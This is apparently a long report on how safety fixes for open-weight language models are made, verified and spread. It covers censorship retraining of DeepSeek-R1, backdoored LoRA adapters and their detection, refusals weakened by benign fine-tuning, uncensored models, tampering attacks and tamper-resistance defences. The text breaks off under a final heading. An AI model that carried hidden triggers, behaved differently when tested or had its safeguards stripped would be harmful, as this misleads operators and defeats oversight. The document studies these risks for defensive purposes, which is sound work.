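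The original DeepSeek-R1 avoided many subjects that the Chinese government censors. eWeek reported that when researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 repeated China's claim to the island and made no financial prediction.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, treated this as a flaw and published a retrained version, R1-1776, in February 2025. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity's experts listed about 300 sensitive topics, and the company trained R1 on some 40,000 prompts about them. When asked the Nvidia question, R1-1776 gave a detailed analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

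Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. Perplexity also found that the new version matched R1 in mathematics and reasoning. As The Decoder pointed out, the company did not disclose where its training answers came from, so outsiders cannot easily check its claim that the model is "unbiased". The card also gives no results for ordinary harmful requests, such as help with a crime, even though training a model to stop evading one kind of question could make it less cautious about others.

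In September 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei and Zhejiang University published DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 with the opposite aim. Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before public release, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, and the new version is meant to meet that standard. According to Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the developers wrote a training set in Chinese and English based on laws and "core values", with a safe answer and the reasoning behind it for each prompt. They trained R1 on these answers, then strengthened the behaviour with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

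According to Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, Huawei reported that the model blocked nearly 100% of common harmful content, which Huawei said included toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive material. The rate fell to 40% when testers disguised their requests through role-play or coded language. The model's overall score was 83%, which Huawei put 8 to 15 percent above models such as the original R1. Its general ability, including knowledge, mathematics and imagining alternatives to real facts, fell by less than 1%.

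Two outside teams, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement, changed the same model's answers about Taiwan in opposite directions, and each described its change as an improvement. They disagreed about what the flaw was because they had different policies. An operator in China could have a legal reason to install DeepSeek-R1-Safe, while an operator elsewhere might consider it damaged.

Huawei's version also combines political censorship with protections that many people would want anywhere. An operator who only wants the model to refuse to help with crimes cannot install that training separately. The headline score does not separate the two either. Anyone offering a "safety update" therefore needs to publish the policy behind it as well as the test results.

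Hugging Face recorded 57,030 downloads of R1-1776 in a month in late 2025, along with 12 quantised copies and 11 further fine-tunes. These numbers are substantial for such a large model. Its 671 billion parameters occupy about 1.34 TB at two bytes each, which would take about 30 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. DeepSeek-R1-Safe is no smaller, and its makers recommend at least eight of Huawei's Atlas servers to run it.

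An outsider's repair also becomes outdated when the developer releases a newer version of the model. Perplexity built R1-1776 from DeepSeek's January weights, so its users did not get the reduction in made-up answers that DeepSeek achieved with R1-0528 in May.

### When the fix comes from a stranger

Perplexity and Huawei are large companies with reputations to lose. Many other publishers of modified models are known only by a username, and hubs hold hundreds of thousands of community adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). Someone could publish an adapter that reduces harmful answers but also contains a backdoor. An operator's tests would confirm the improvement and miss the backdoor, because none of the test prompts would contain the trigger.

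Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor in the adapter file itself. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the weight change BA that a LoRA adapter makes. Mathematically, this change is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength σ. One of their measures is the share of the total strength that belongs to the strongest direction:

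E = σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

An adapter with strengths of 4, 3 and 3 has an E of 0.4, while one with strengths of 8, 1 and 1 has an E of 0.8. The researchers expected poisoned adapters to be more concentrated, because a backdoor usually links one trigger to one response, whereas an ordinary task needs many small adjustments. For each adapter, they calculated five such measures for each of four matrices in one layer. They then trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The classifier made no mistakes on 100 new adapters, half of them poisoned, for each of three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

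The score is impressive, but the test was small. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 6%, or 6,000 false alarms on a hub with 100,000 clean adapters. The triggers were also simple, and the attackers did not know about the detector. Each model family needed its own classifier.

The warning signs may depend on how the attacker trained the adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also reports perfect separation, on a small Qwen model, using measures of the overall size of BA, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found size to be among their weakest indicators. A detector that looks for concentration could also wrongly flag a legitimate safety fix. The Safety Direction Adapter has rank 1, so all of its strength is in one direction and its E is exactly 1.

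Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a way to look for backdoors without a collection of poisoned models. A script compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's and lists the words that the change affects most. A language model then reads this one-page list with a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and flags anything suspicious. The backdoor in the main test made a very small coding model send web requests to the wrong address when a trigger appeared.

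| What the language model read | Backdoored full fine-tunes found | Backdoored adapters found |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weight change | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of the two models' outputs | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

The weight summary worked well on full fine-tunes, with false alarms on only 7 of 320 clean ones, but it failed completely on adapters. Comparing which words the two models favoured on six example tasks worked much better and took little compute. Still, operators should not rely on it yet. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method, and the weight summary missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of an address.

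The language model flagged far fewer backdoored models, only 1 of the 47, when the statement of purpose said that the change of address was intended. Someone who publishes a safety adapter could state exactly what it should change, so that reviewers can more easily spot any other change.

Merging makes these checks harder. Someone with the original weights can still recover the combined change, but that change may come from several adapters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the detection of backdoors spread by combining adapters as an open problem.

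### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets an operator check where a file came from. The publisher calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and signs the list with a private key. The operator recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. If anyone has altered even one weight after signing, the check fails. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore, a free signing service, also records who signed what in a public log.

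Tools for signing models already exist. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, has released version 1.0 of one that works on models of any size and format. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that people who serve models still have to check signatures manually. IBM signs some of its Granite models and calls the feature experimental. Few hobbyists are likely to check those signatures, because IBM's *Signature verification* instructs users to install a separate program and confirm that the signer was a particular IBM address.

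A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the key holder signed, but not that they are safe or that a fix works. Someone who poisons an adapter can also give it a valid signature. Google (2025) similarly says on its security blog that an honest publisher's signature protects users only if nobody had already compromised the computers that trained the model.

A signature also does not expire when someone finds a flaw in the model. If DeepSeek had signed both the January and May versions of R1, both signatures would still be valid today. An operator has to check elsewhere for a newer version.

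Many publishers sign only a model's weights, not its chat template or configuration. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) showed that this lets an attacker change the model's behaviour without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry AI security coalition CoSAI, proposes also signing information about a model, which could include records of what it was made from.

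Repackaging breaks the developer's signature even when the packager is honest. Quantisation changes almost every byte, so the hashes no longer match. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every fine-tuned or quantised version needs a new signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the resulting problem a "verifiability gap". If bartowski signed all 25 quantised versions of Gemma 4 12B, the signatures would prove that the files came from bartowski, but users would still have to trust that the files were made from Google's latest weights.

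### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Most people who weaken a model's safeguards do so by accident. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could make it more willing to answer harmful requests.

In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues published a much larger study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five harmless public datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The table covers the 120 versions trained with LoRA, 15 for each model.

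| Model | Harmful requests answered before | Versions with a rise of at least 10 points | Harmful requests answered by those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
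| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |

Each LoRA run used only 1,600 examples. Updating all the weights weakened the safeguards more, and the 18 versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B trained that way answered between 41% and 84% of harmful requests.

The type of data mattered greatly. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and helpful answers, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions trained on it across the seven main models. Medical exam questions didn't weaken refusals in any model, and school mathematics problems weakened them only in OLMo-2-13B. Alpaca may do more harm because it teaches the model to start helping whatever the user asks, while the mathematics problems teach a narrower skill.

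But an operator cannot assume that training on mathematics is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial damage after training on the same mathematics problems, including in Llama-3.1-8B, which had kept its refusals in the larger study. The two studies used different training settings and safety tests, either of which could explain the different results. *RefusalGuard* also offers a fine-tuning method that preserves much more of a model's safety, but it helps only operators who choose to use it.

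Cao and colleagues then looked for the cause. A fine-tuned model might have stopped recognising that a request is harmful, or it might recognise the harm and answer anyway. To find out, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal state. They applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions and measured how far apart the two kinds of request were:

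d′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless requests) ÷ spread of the scores

Every fine-tuned version had between 97% and 113% of the original separation at the last word of the user's request, even one that answered 92% of harmful requests. At the end of the chat template, just before the model starts its answer, the versions with weakened refusals had a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the other versions.

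The 38% reflects two changes. The gap between the averages shrank to 0.53 of its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives about 0.41, close to the measured median.

So the models still recognized harmful requests but used that information less when they began to answer. A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Still, the loss of separation closely tracked the loss of refusals across all 138 versions, with a rank correlation of −0.87. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which harmless training disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition into refusal. This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues could restore refusals with a single training example, since the model would not have had to relearn which requests are harmful.

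Chance also affects the results. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and data three times with different random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices in training. Results for the same combination differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. An operator whose model has passed a safety test therefore needs to repeat the test after adding a few documents and training again. So does a company that installs a developer's repaired weights and repeats its own fine-tuning on them.

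### Safeguards removed on purpose

Some people modify models to stop them from refusing requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched Hugging Face for names and descriptions that suggest this and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 2025. The repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

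The count is uncertain. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which could catch models whose makers had no interest in removing safeguards, but the search would have missed any modified model that did not advertise the change. The download figures exclude about a tenth of the repositories.

The study also tested 20 of the modified models on 50 unsafe requests. These models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Smaller models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for home computers. Hosting firms rarely offered modified models (OpenRouter listed only one among 529 models), so a rule that applied only to hosting firms would miss nearly all use of them.

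Although there are many repositories, five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads and twenty served 85.8%. If a hub removed those accounts, casual users would have more trouble finding a modified model, but other people could upload the files again, as they did after Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2.

No current model seems able to prevent such changes. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the University of Waterloo, the safety organisation FAR.AI and other institutions, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied more fully and were more specific and convincing. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least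 one such attack.

University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models tested as among the most popular, which is slightly misleading. Five were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The main tests also covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters, although early results for models with 32 and 70 billion were no better. The failure of those five Llama versions makes the result more worrying, because they had the best chance of passing.

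If a developer releases new weights with stronger refusals, some people will remove those refusals from their copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards after OpenAI released it.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. The usual approach is to simulate an attacker during training and adjust the model until the attack stops working. If W stands for the model's weights and A for an attack that changes them, the developer looks for

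the W that minimises [ the greatest harm any A can produce from W ], while keeping the loss of ability below a set limit

Finding the worst possible attack at every step of training would take far too much computing, so each method uses a shortcut. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) trains a second network to produce harmful adapters and trains the main model to stay safe with them attached, alternating between the two. Across ten models and 52 kinds of attack, the researchers found that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier defences and lowered performance on tests of general ability by less than 0.5%.

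Earlier methods also did well in their inventors' tests. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven of them, not including AntiDote, and applied each to three models. None withstood the strongest attacks while keeping the model useful. One published model hardened with a method called TAR scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, down from 0.45. Casper and colleagues had already noticed that papers often claim resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, but independent testers usually break the defences within several hundred. An outside team therefore needs to confirm AntiDote's results before a developer relies on them.

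Some of these defences may still help against weaker threats. In a milder test, only 2% of the training data was harmful and training stopped after at most 64 steps. Under those conditions, a method called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The test is closer to the case of a well-meaning operator whose data contains a few bad examples, because a hostile operator would train for longer.

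### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another option is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's pretraining data, the documents from which it first learns language. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the total. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents. In another, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

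The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats and did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also quickly, if accidentally, revived the unwanted knowledge in models with one of those added safeguards, but not in the filtered models.

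A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions well when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, helped prevent this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the information.

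Filtering training data also works for only some flaws. A model can do without detailed knowledge of how to modify a virus, but no keyword list could remove the idea of flattery from the data, so filtering would not have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy. Jailbreaks that draw on common knowledge would be equally hard to prevent this way.

Researchers disagree about why the filtered models relearned so slowly. Missing information may be one reason, but relearning speed also depends partly on the mathematical form of the weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) demonstrates this with an experiment on the same models. Weights can be rewritten in a different form that gives exactly the same answers. After such a rewrite, the unfiltered model recovered the knowledge more slowly than the strictly filtered one, although it had read all the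 dangerous text. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that the knowledge is absent. The experiment does not show that filtering is useless, but a developer should not present one relearning test as a guarantee.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on filtering by suppressing a subject during pretraining. They trained a model on filtered text but regularly inserted steps that made it worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. It is unknown whether the advantage holds at the size of the models people actually use.

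Özcan and colleagues argue that it is too early to dismiss such safeguards and that developers should invest more in them. But all of them have to be in place before release. A developer could add tamper-resistant training to reissued weights, but a hostile operator would keep the old ones. Filtering the training data means training a new model from scratch, so a developer who discovers three months after release that its model knows too much about pathogens can filter the data only for the next model.

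## How notice of a fix travels and who installs it

A fix issued after a model's release reaches only the operators who hear about it or whose suppliers do, whereas a safeguard the developer adds before release reaches everyone who downloads the model.

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a model called Example-8B. A small company fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations from pharmacies, a hobbyist publishes a quantised copy of the fine-tuned model, and a pharmacy runs that copy as its website chatbot. The developer then finds that Example-8B tends to agree with users who have decided to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The developer publishes corrected weights and describes the problem in the model card.

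The pharmacy is three steps downstream of the developer and has probably never opened the developer's page. Before the pharmacy's chatbot improves, the company has to notice the announcement, repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights and publish the result. The hobbyist then has to notice that release and quantise the new model, and the pharmacy has to notice the new files and install them. If any of them misses the notice or decides the work isn't worth the trouble, the chatbot keeps its flaw.

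### Where a developer can post a notice

A model card is a text file that starts with a block of machine-readable metadata. The developer can describe a flaw and its fix in full detail in the card, but only people who open the page will see it. Software that loads a model by name doesn't display the card, and Hugging Face doesn't require models to have one.

Nearly all popular models have a model card, but few cards give an operator much to act on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had some safety content, though this was identified by keyword search, so even a brief disclaimer could count. Many safety sections warned only that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any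 tests or the conditions in which the model fails. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how much its card covered. The paper proposes a standard safety card that would list the models a model was derived from, the source of its safety training and its test results.

A change log, such as Microsoft's for Phi-3-mini, lists what the developer changed in each version. On Hugging Face, the commit history is a rough substitute, but many entries are generic upload messages, and people have to look for them. According to Hugging Face's *Notifications*, the hub by default notifies people who watch a developer's account about new discussions, comments and pull requests (proposed changes). That list does not include files the developer uploads directly, so a developer who replaces a model's weights should also open a discussion about it.

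A developer who publishes a fix under a new name, as DeepSeek did with R1-0528, can link to it from the old model's page. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a metadata field for this, new_version. If the newer model's card names a still newer one, the link leads to the latest. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* says the developer has to add the field to the older model's card, which then displays a banner. Other people can suggest the link, as the Hugging Face employee victor did for one model in *Point to newer version*, but someone who controls the repository has to accept the change. The banner doesn't show whether the old version is unsafe or just outdated.

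Hugging Face's *Webhooks* explains how anyone can also have the hub alert their software when a repository changes, even if someone else owns it. The hobbyist could use these alerts to convert each new version of the company's model automatically. But somebody has to set this up in advance, and the alert alone does not show whether the developer fixed a dangerous flaw or a spelling mistake.

Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes an option that lets developers require people to share their username and email address before downloading a model. Hugging Face grants access to individuals rather than organisations, so an address may belong to an employee who has since left. The resulting list also includes only direct downloaders, so in the example it would include the fine-tuning company but not the pharmacy. Most models have no such list. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies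 of Open Intelligence* that gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads of popular models in 2025.

The hub can also warn users by showing the results of its file scans on a model's page, but the scans cannot detect bad medical advice. An author can tag a model as not suitable for all audiences, which makes visitors click through a message before they see the model card, but Hugging Face describes no similar message for a known flaw.

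A machine-readable advisory is a notice in a fixed format that software can search. A hub could use it to mark every affected page, and the program that loads a model could check it at startup, so an operator would get the warning without visiting any page. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) recommends creating such records for AI models and describes the lack of them as an obstacle to better security tools.

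### A sample advisory

An advisory for the invented flaw might contain the following entries. All the test results are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Model encourages users to stop taking prescribed medicines |
| Versions affected | Example-8B 1.0 and 1.1, with a checksum for each weight file; treat derivatives as affected until tested |
| Conditions | Ordinary conversation in which the user has already announced the decision; no jailbreak needed |
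| Fix | Example-8B 1.2 (full weights), or a 40 MB adapter for version 1.1 only |
| Test result | In 1,000 new conversations, harmful agreement fell from 31% to 2% with version 1.2, and to 9% with the adapter |
| Known side effects | Refusals of harmless questions about medicines rose from 3% to 5% |
| Not tested | Four-bit copies; languages other than English |

The conditions help operators judge how urgent the fix is. A company that uses Example-8B to write code can probably wait, while the pharmacy should act at once. The pharmacy can see from the side effects that it should expect a few more customer complaints, and the hobbyist can see from the last row that they should test the four-bit copy before publishing it.

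A program could compare the checksums in the advisory with those of the files on an operator's computer. It would detect an exact copy of version 1.1 but miss the pharmacy's copy, because fine-tuning and quantisation both change the files. To warn the pharmacy, the program would need a reliable record that the pharmacy's model descends from Example-8B.

### Flagged models that people still use

The best evidence of what happens after a public warning comes from models with unsafe files. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. They searched for the models' names in public GitHub code, looked up derivatives on Hugging Face, and checked that site's Spaces, which are web applications people can try.

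| Where the models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that distribute software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One small model that classifies the sentiment of text appeared in all four places. It was published by an account called lxyuan and had been downloaded more than 655,000 times. Protect AI flagged it because one of its files uses the unsafe pickle format. Nguyen and colleagues found the model's name in 449 projects and 82 Spaces, and five of the projects built it into ready-to-run software packages. Only four of the model's 24 fine-tuned derivatives had moved to the safer safetensors format.

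Nguyen and colleagues then examined how programmers load flagged models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 projects. They found no code that checked where a model came from or whether its files matched a known hash. The code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flaw in 554 places, and 553 of these lacked protection. About half used a loading function that offered no safeguard, and most of the others left an available safeguard off.

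Programmers whose software fetches a model by name may never see a warning posted on the model's page. Nguyen and colleagues suggest showing the warning during download instead. Many AI libraries use the same few download functions, so changing those functions would reach a large share of programmers.

The counts don't measure how many people are in danger. A project that names a model may no longer be in use, and the most frequently named model was one that Hugging Face made for software tests. The study also doesn't establish whether programmers added a model before or after Protect AI flagged it, and some of the flags may be false alarms. On the other hand, the search could not detect private code or model names that a program assembles as it runs.

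These are mostly flaws in files rather than in behaviour, so the figures are only indirect evidence about a model like Example-8B. Notices of behavioural flaws may well reach fewer people, because file scans can't detect these flaws and trigger a warning on the page. But users are more likely to notice bad answers than an unsafe file format, and their complaints might prompt an operator to look for a fix.

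### Finding the derivatives

Derivatives can inherit flaws from the models they come from, so an advisory should also reach the people who make and run the derivatives, and the developer has to find those people first.

On Hugging Face, the main record of a model's ancestry is the base_model field in its card. The maker names one parent there, or several for a merged model, and the hub links the pages. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out that the field is optional and self-reported, and that the hub has no way to verify it. Errors can be accidental, for example when someone re-uploads a model and omits its source.

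The gaps in lineage records seem to be large. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, but more than 200,000 models carried a Qwen tag. Alibaba cannot easily tell how many of the other roughly 87,000 come from its weights. A parent was listed for only 22.2% of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, although some of the rest may not have had one. The hub's metadata often lacked details such as a model's derivation, so Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record these details for their study of popular models.

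*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compared the configuration files of parent models with those of their derivatives. Makers of derivatives often added settings for 4-bit or 8-bit copies and dropped the defaults for generating text, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A missing temperature setting can help to identify a derivative, but a fix in the generation settings could also disappear when someone makes a derivative.

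Ogawa and colleagues try to work out the family tree from the models' behaviour. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the answers it trained on, and its descendants keep much of that increase. For a model m, a prompt x and a known answer y, let S be the average log-probability that m gives to each token of y. The researchers then compare two models, f and m, on examples from one task:

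δ(f → m) = average over the examples of [ S for m − S for f ]

Suppose model B is model A with extra training on law, and model C is B with extra training on medicine. From B to C, δ is large for medicine and close to zero for law. From A to C, it is large for both, which suggests another model in between. From C to B, it is negative for medicine, so C is unlikely to be B's parent. The researchers' method, TRACE-Edge (unrelated to the TRACE safety benchmark), scores every possible parent-child pair in this way and picks the tree with the highest total score.

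In tests on 25 small family trees, TRACE-Edge found the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers used the actual training examples. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. But the method needs a list of every task that anyone in the family trained on, and it assumes that no model is missing from the tree. A developer would rarely have a full task list or a complete tree for a real family on a hub. The method also covers only fine-tuning, so it cannot place merged models, and Ogawa and colleagues did not test it on quantised copies.

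An earlier method, MoTHer, compares the models' weights. Ogawa and colleagues wanted to avoid comparing weights because some companies keep theirs private, but privacy is not an obstacle for models on a public hub. Either method could help a hub find suspicious or missing base_model entries. A hub should not rely on TRACE-Edge alone to decide who receives a warning, because it misidentifies a quarter of parent models.

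### How information fades along the chain

Even when a model's ancestry is recorded correctly, people often fail to pass information on. The clearest measurements concern licence terms that forbid uses such as surveillance or malware. Developers who set these terms expect anyone who makes a derivative to repeat them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected 2,142,823 model repositories from Hugging Face in October 2025 and found about a million links between parent and child models. They then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models that had such terms.

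The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

share remaining after h steps ≈ 2^(−h ÷ 1.31)

This curve gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The pharmacy's model is two steps from Example-8B, because the pharmacy runs the hobbyist's quantised copy unchanged.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether outsiders could work out from public records which rules applied to a model. They could for only 38% of models one step from the source. The share was sometimes above half between two and four steps, then fell to 26% at six and 9% at seven. This uneven pattern suggests that distance from the source is not the only cause of the gaps, and that much of the information is lost at the first step.

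Licence restrictions weakened less among software packages on PyPI, the main collection of Python code. Xu and colleagues scored how restrictive each package's licence was, starting from packages with a score of 1. The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off. Packages list their dependencies in a form that software can read, which probably helps. But the score measures restrictiveness rather than the share of models that keep a restriction, so the two sets of figures are only loosely comparable.

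A hub could require better records, but how much this helps depends on the rule. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which models with missing licence information inherit their parents' restrictions. When the hub enforced it on fewer than half of those models, outsiders could trace restrictions no further than before, because many model families had no usable licence information anywhere upstream. A rule requiring every model to declare a definite licence began to help at 25% enforcement. If the same holds for ancestry, a hub should ask makers to name a model's parents rather than try to fill the gaps from incomplete records.

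People often leave out notices that a licence requires. Common open-source licences require anyone who redistributes a model to include the licence text and credit the makers. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, 2026) examined 124,278 chains that ran from a dataset through a model to an application. Only 5.75% of the applications preserved compliant notices from the models they used.

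Packagers might pass on safety advisories more reliably than licence terms, because they gain nothing from repeating a restriction but may want to offer users a safer model. However, passing on new weights can take days of work, whereas copying a licence takes a minute and needs no testing. No licence described here requires packagers to pass on new weights.

### How much of a model's use a fix covers

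A developer choosing between forms of fix needs to consider how many people will install each one as well as how well it works. A simple formula combines the two:

coverage = sum of (share of use × adoption × effectiveness)

The sum covers each kind of copy. Share of use is that kind's fraction of the model's total use, adoption is the fraction of that use where someone installs the fix, and effectiveness is the fraction of harmful answers the fix prevents.

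Suppose direct copies of Example-8B account for 30% of its use, quantised copies for 50% and fine-tuned models for 20%. The developer can issue either new weights that prevent 90% of harmful answers or an adapter that prevents 60%. These numbers and the adoption rates below are invented.

| Kind of copy | Share of use | Adoption of new weights | Adoption of adapter | Adapter loaded by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
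| Direct | 30% | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Quantised | 50% | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | 20% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| **Coverage** | | **35%** | **12%** | **48%** |

For the new weights, the calculation is

0.9 × (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.351

The adoption rates reflect who has to install the fix. Many direct users get new weights automatically when their software restarts, unless they have pinned an old version. Users of quantised copies depend on a packager to quantise the new weights. Very few owners of fine-tuned models switch, because they would have to repeat their training. The adapter is easier to add to a fine-tuned model, but each operator has to find and load it, and many programs for quantised models make loading it awkward.

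In this example, even an adapter that prevented every harmful answer would cover only 20% of use, because operators install it for only that share. Coverage rises to 48% if the software that runs the model loads the adapter by default and the adapter stays on for 80% of use. The decision to load it then moves from thousands of operators to the makers of a few programs, such as Ollama and vLLM. Loading the adapter by default would still beat the new weights if it stayed on for only 60% of use.

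Packagers could make almost as large a difference. If they raised adoption of the new weights among quantised copies from 40% to 80%, coverage would rise from 35% to 53%. A few accounts might manage this, since Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that repackage models, including LM Studio's community account, had more than 22% of recent downloads.

The invented share for quantised copies is high compared with the download figures, though it could be realistic for a model that people mostly run at home. Longpre and colleagues found that quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads among popular models in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. If quantised copies made up 12% of Example-8B's use, direct copies 70% and fine-tuned models 18%, the new weights would cover 43% of use and the voluntary adapter 17%. The default adapter would still cover 48%, because its adoption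 rate is the same for every kind of copy.

The same study suggests that repairs would have to cover more models than Hugging Face's figures imply. Longpre and colleagues classed a model as popular if it appeared in the hub's weekly top 200 at any time over five years. The 2,875 models that met this definition made up 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face later gave the same percentage for just the 200 most downloaded models, probably by mistake.

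The adapter's effectiveness on quantised copies, which the sample advisory lists as untested, is the least certain number in the example. If the adapter prevented only 30% of harmful answers on those copies instead of 60%, loading it by default would cover 36% of use, about the same as the new weights.

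## Comparison with software vulnerability disclosure

Software makers also have to get fixes onto machines they do not control, and many follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and the public hears about it when a fix is ready. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. The practice suits flaws in the programs that run AI models, but several of its steps work poorly for flaws in a model's behaviour.

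### The process in software

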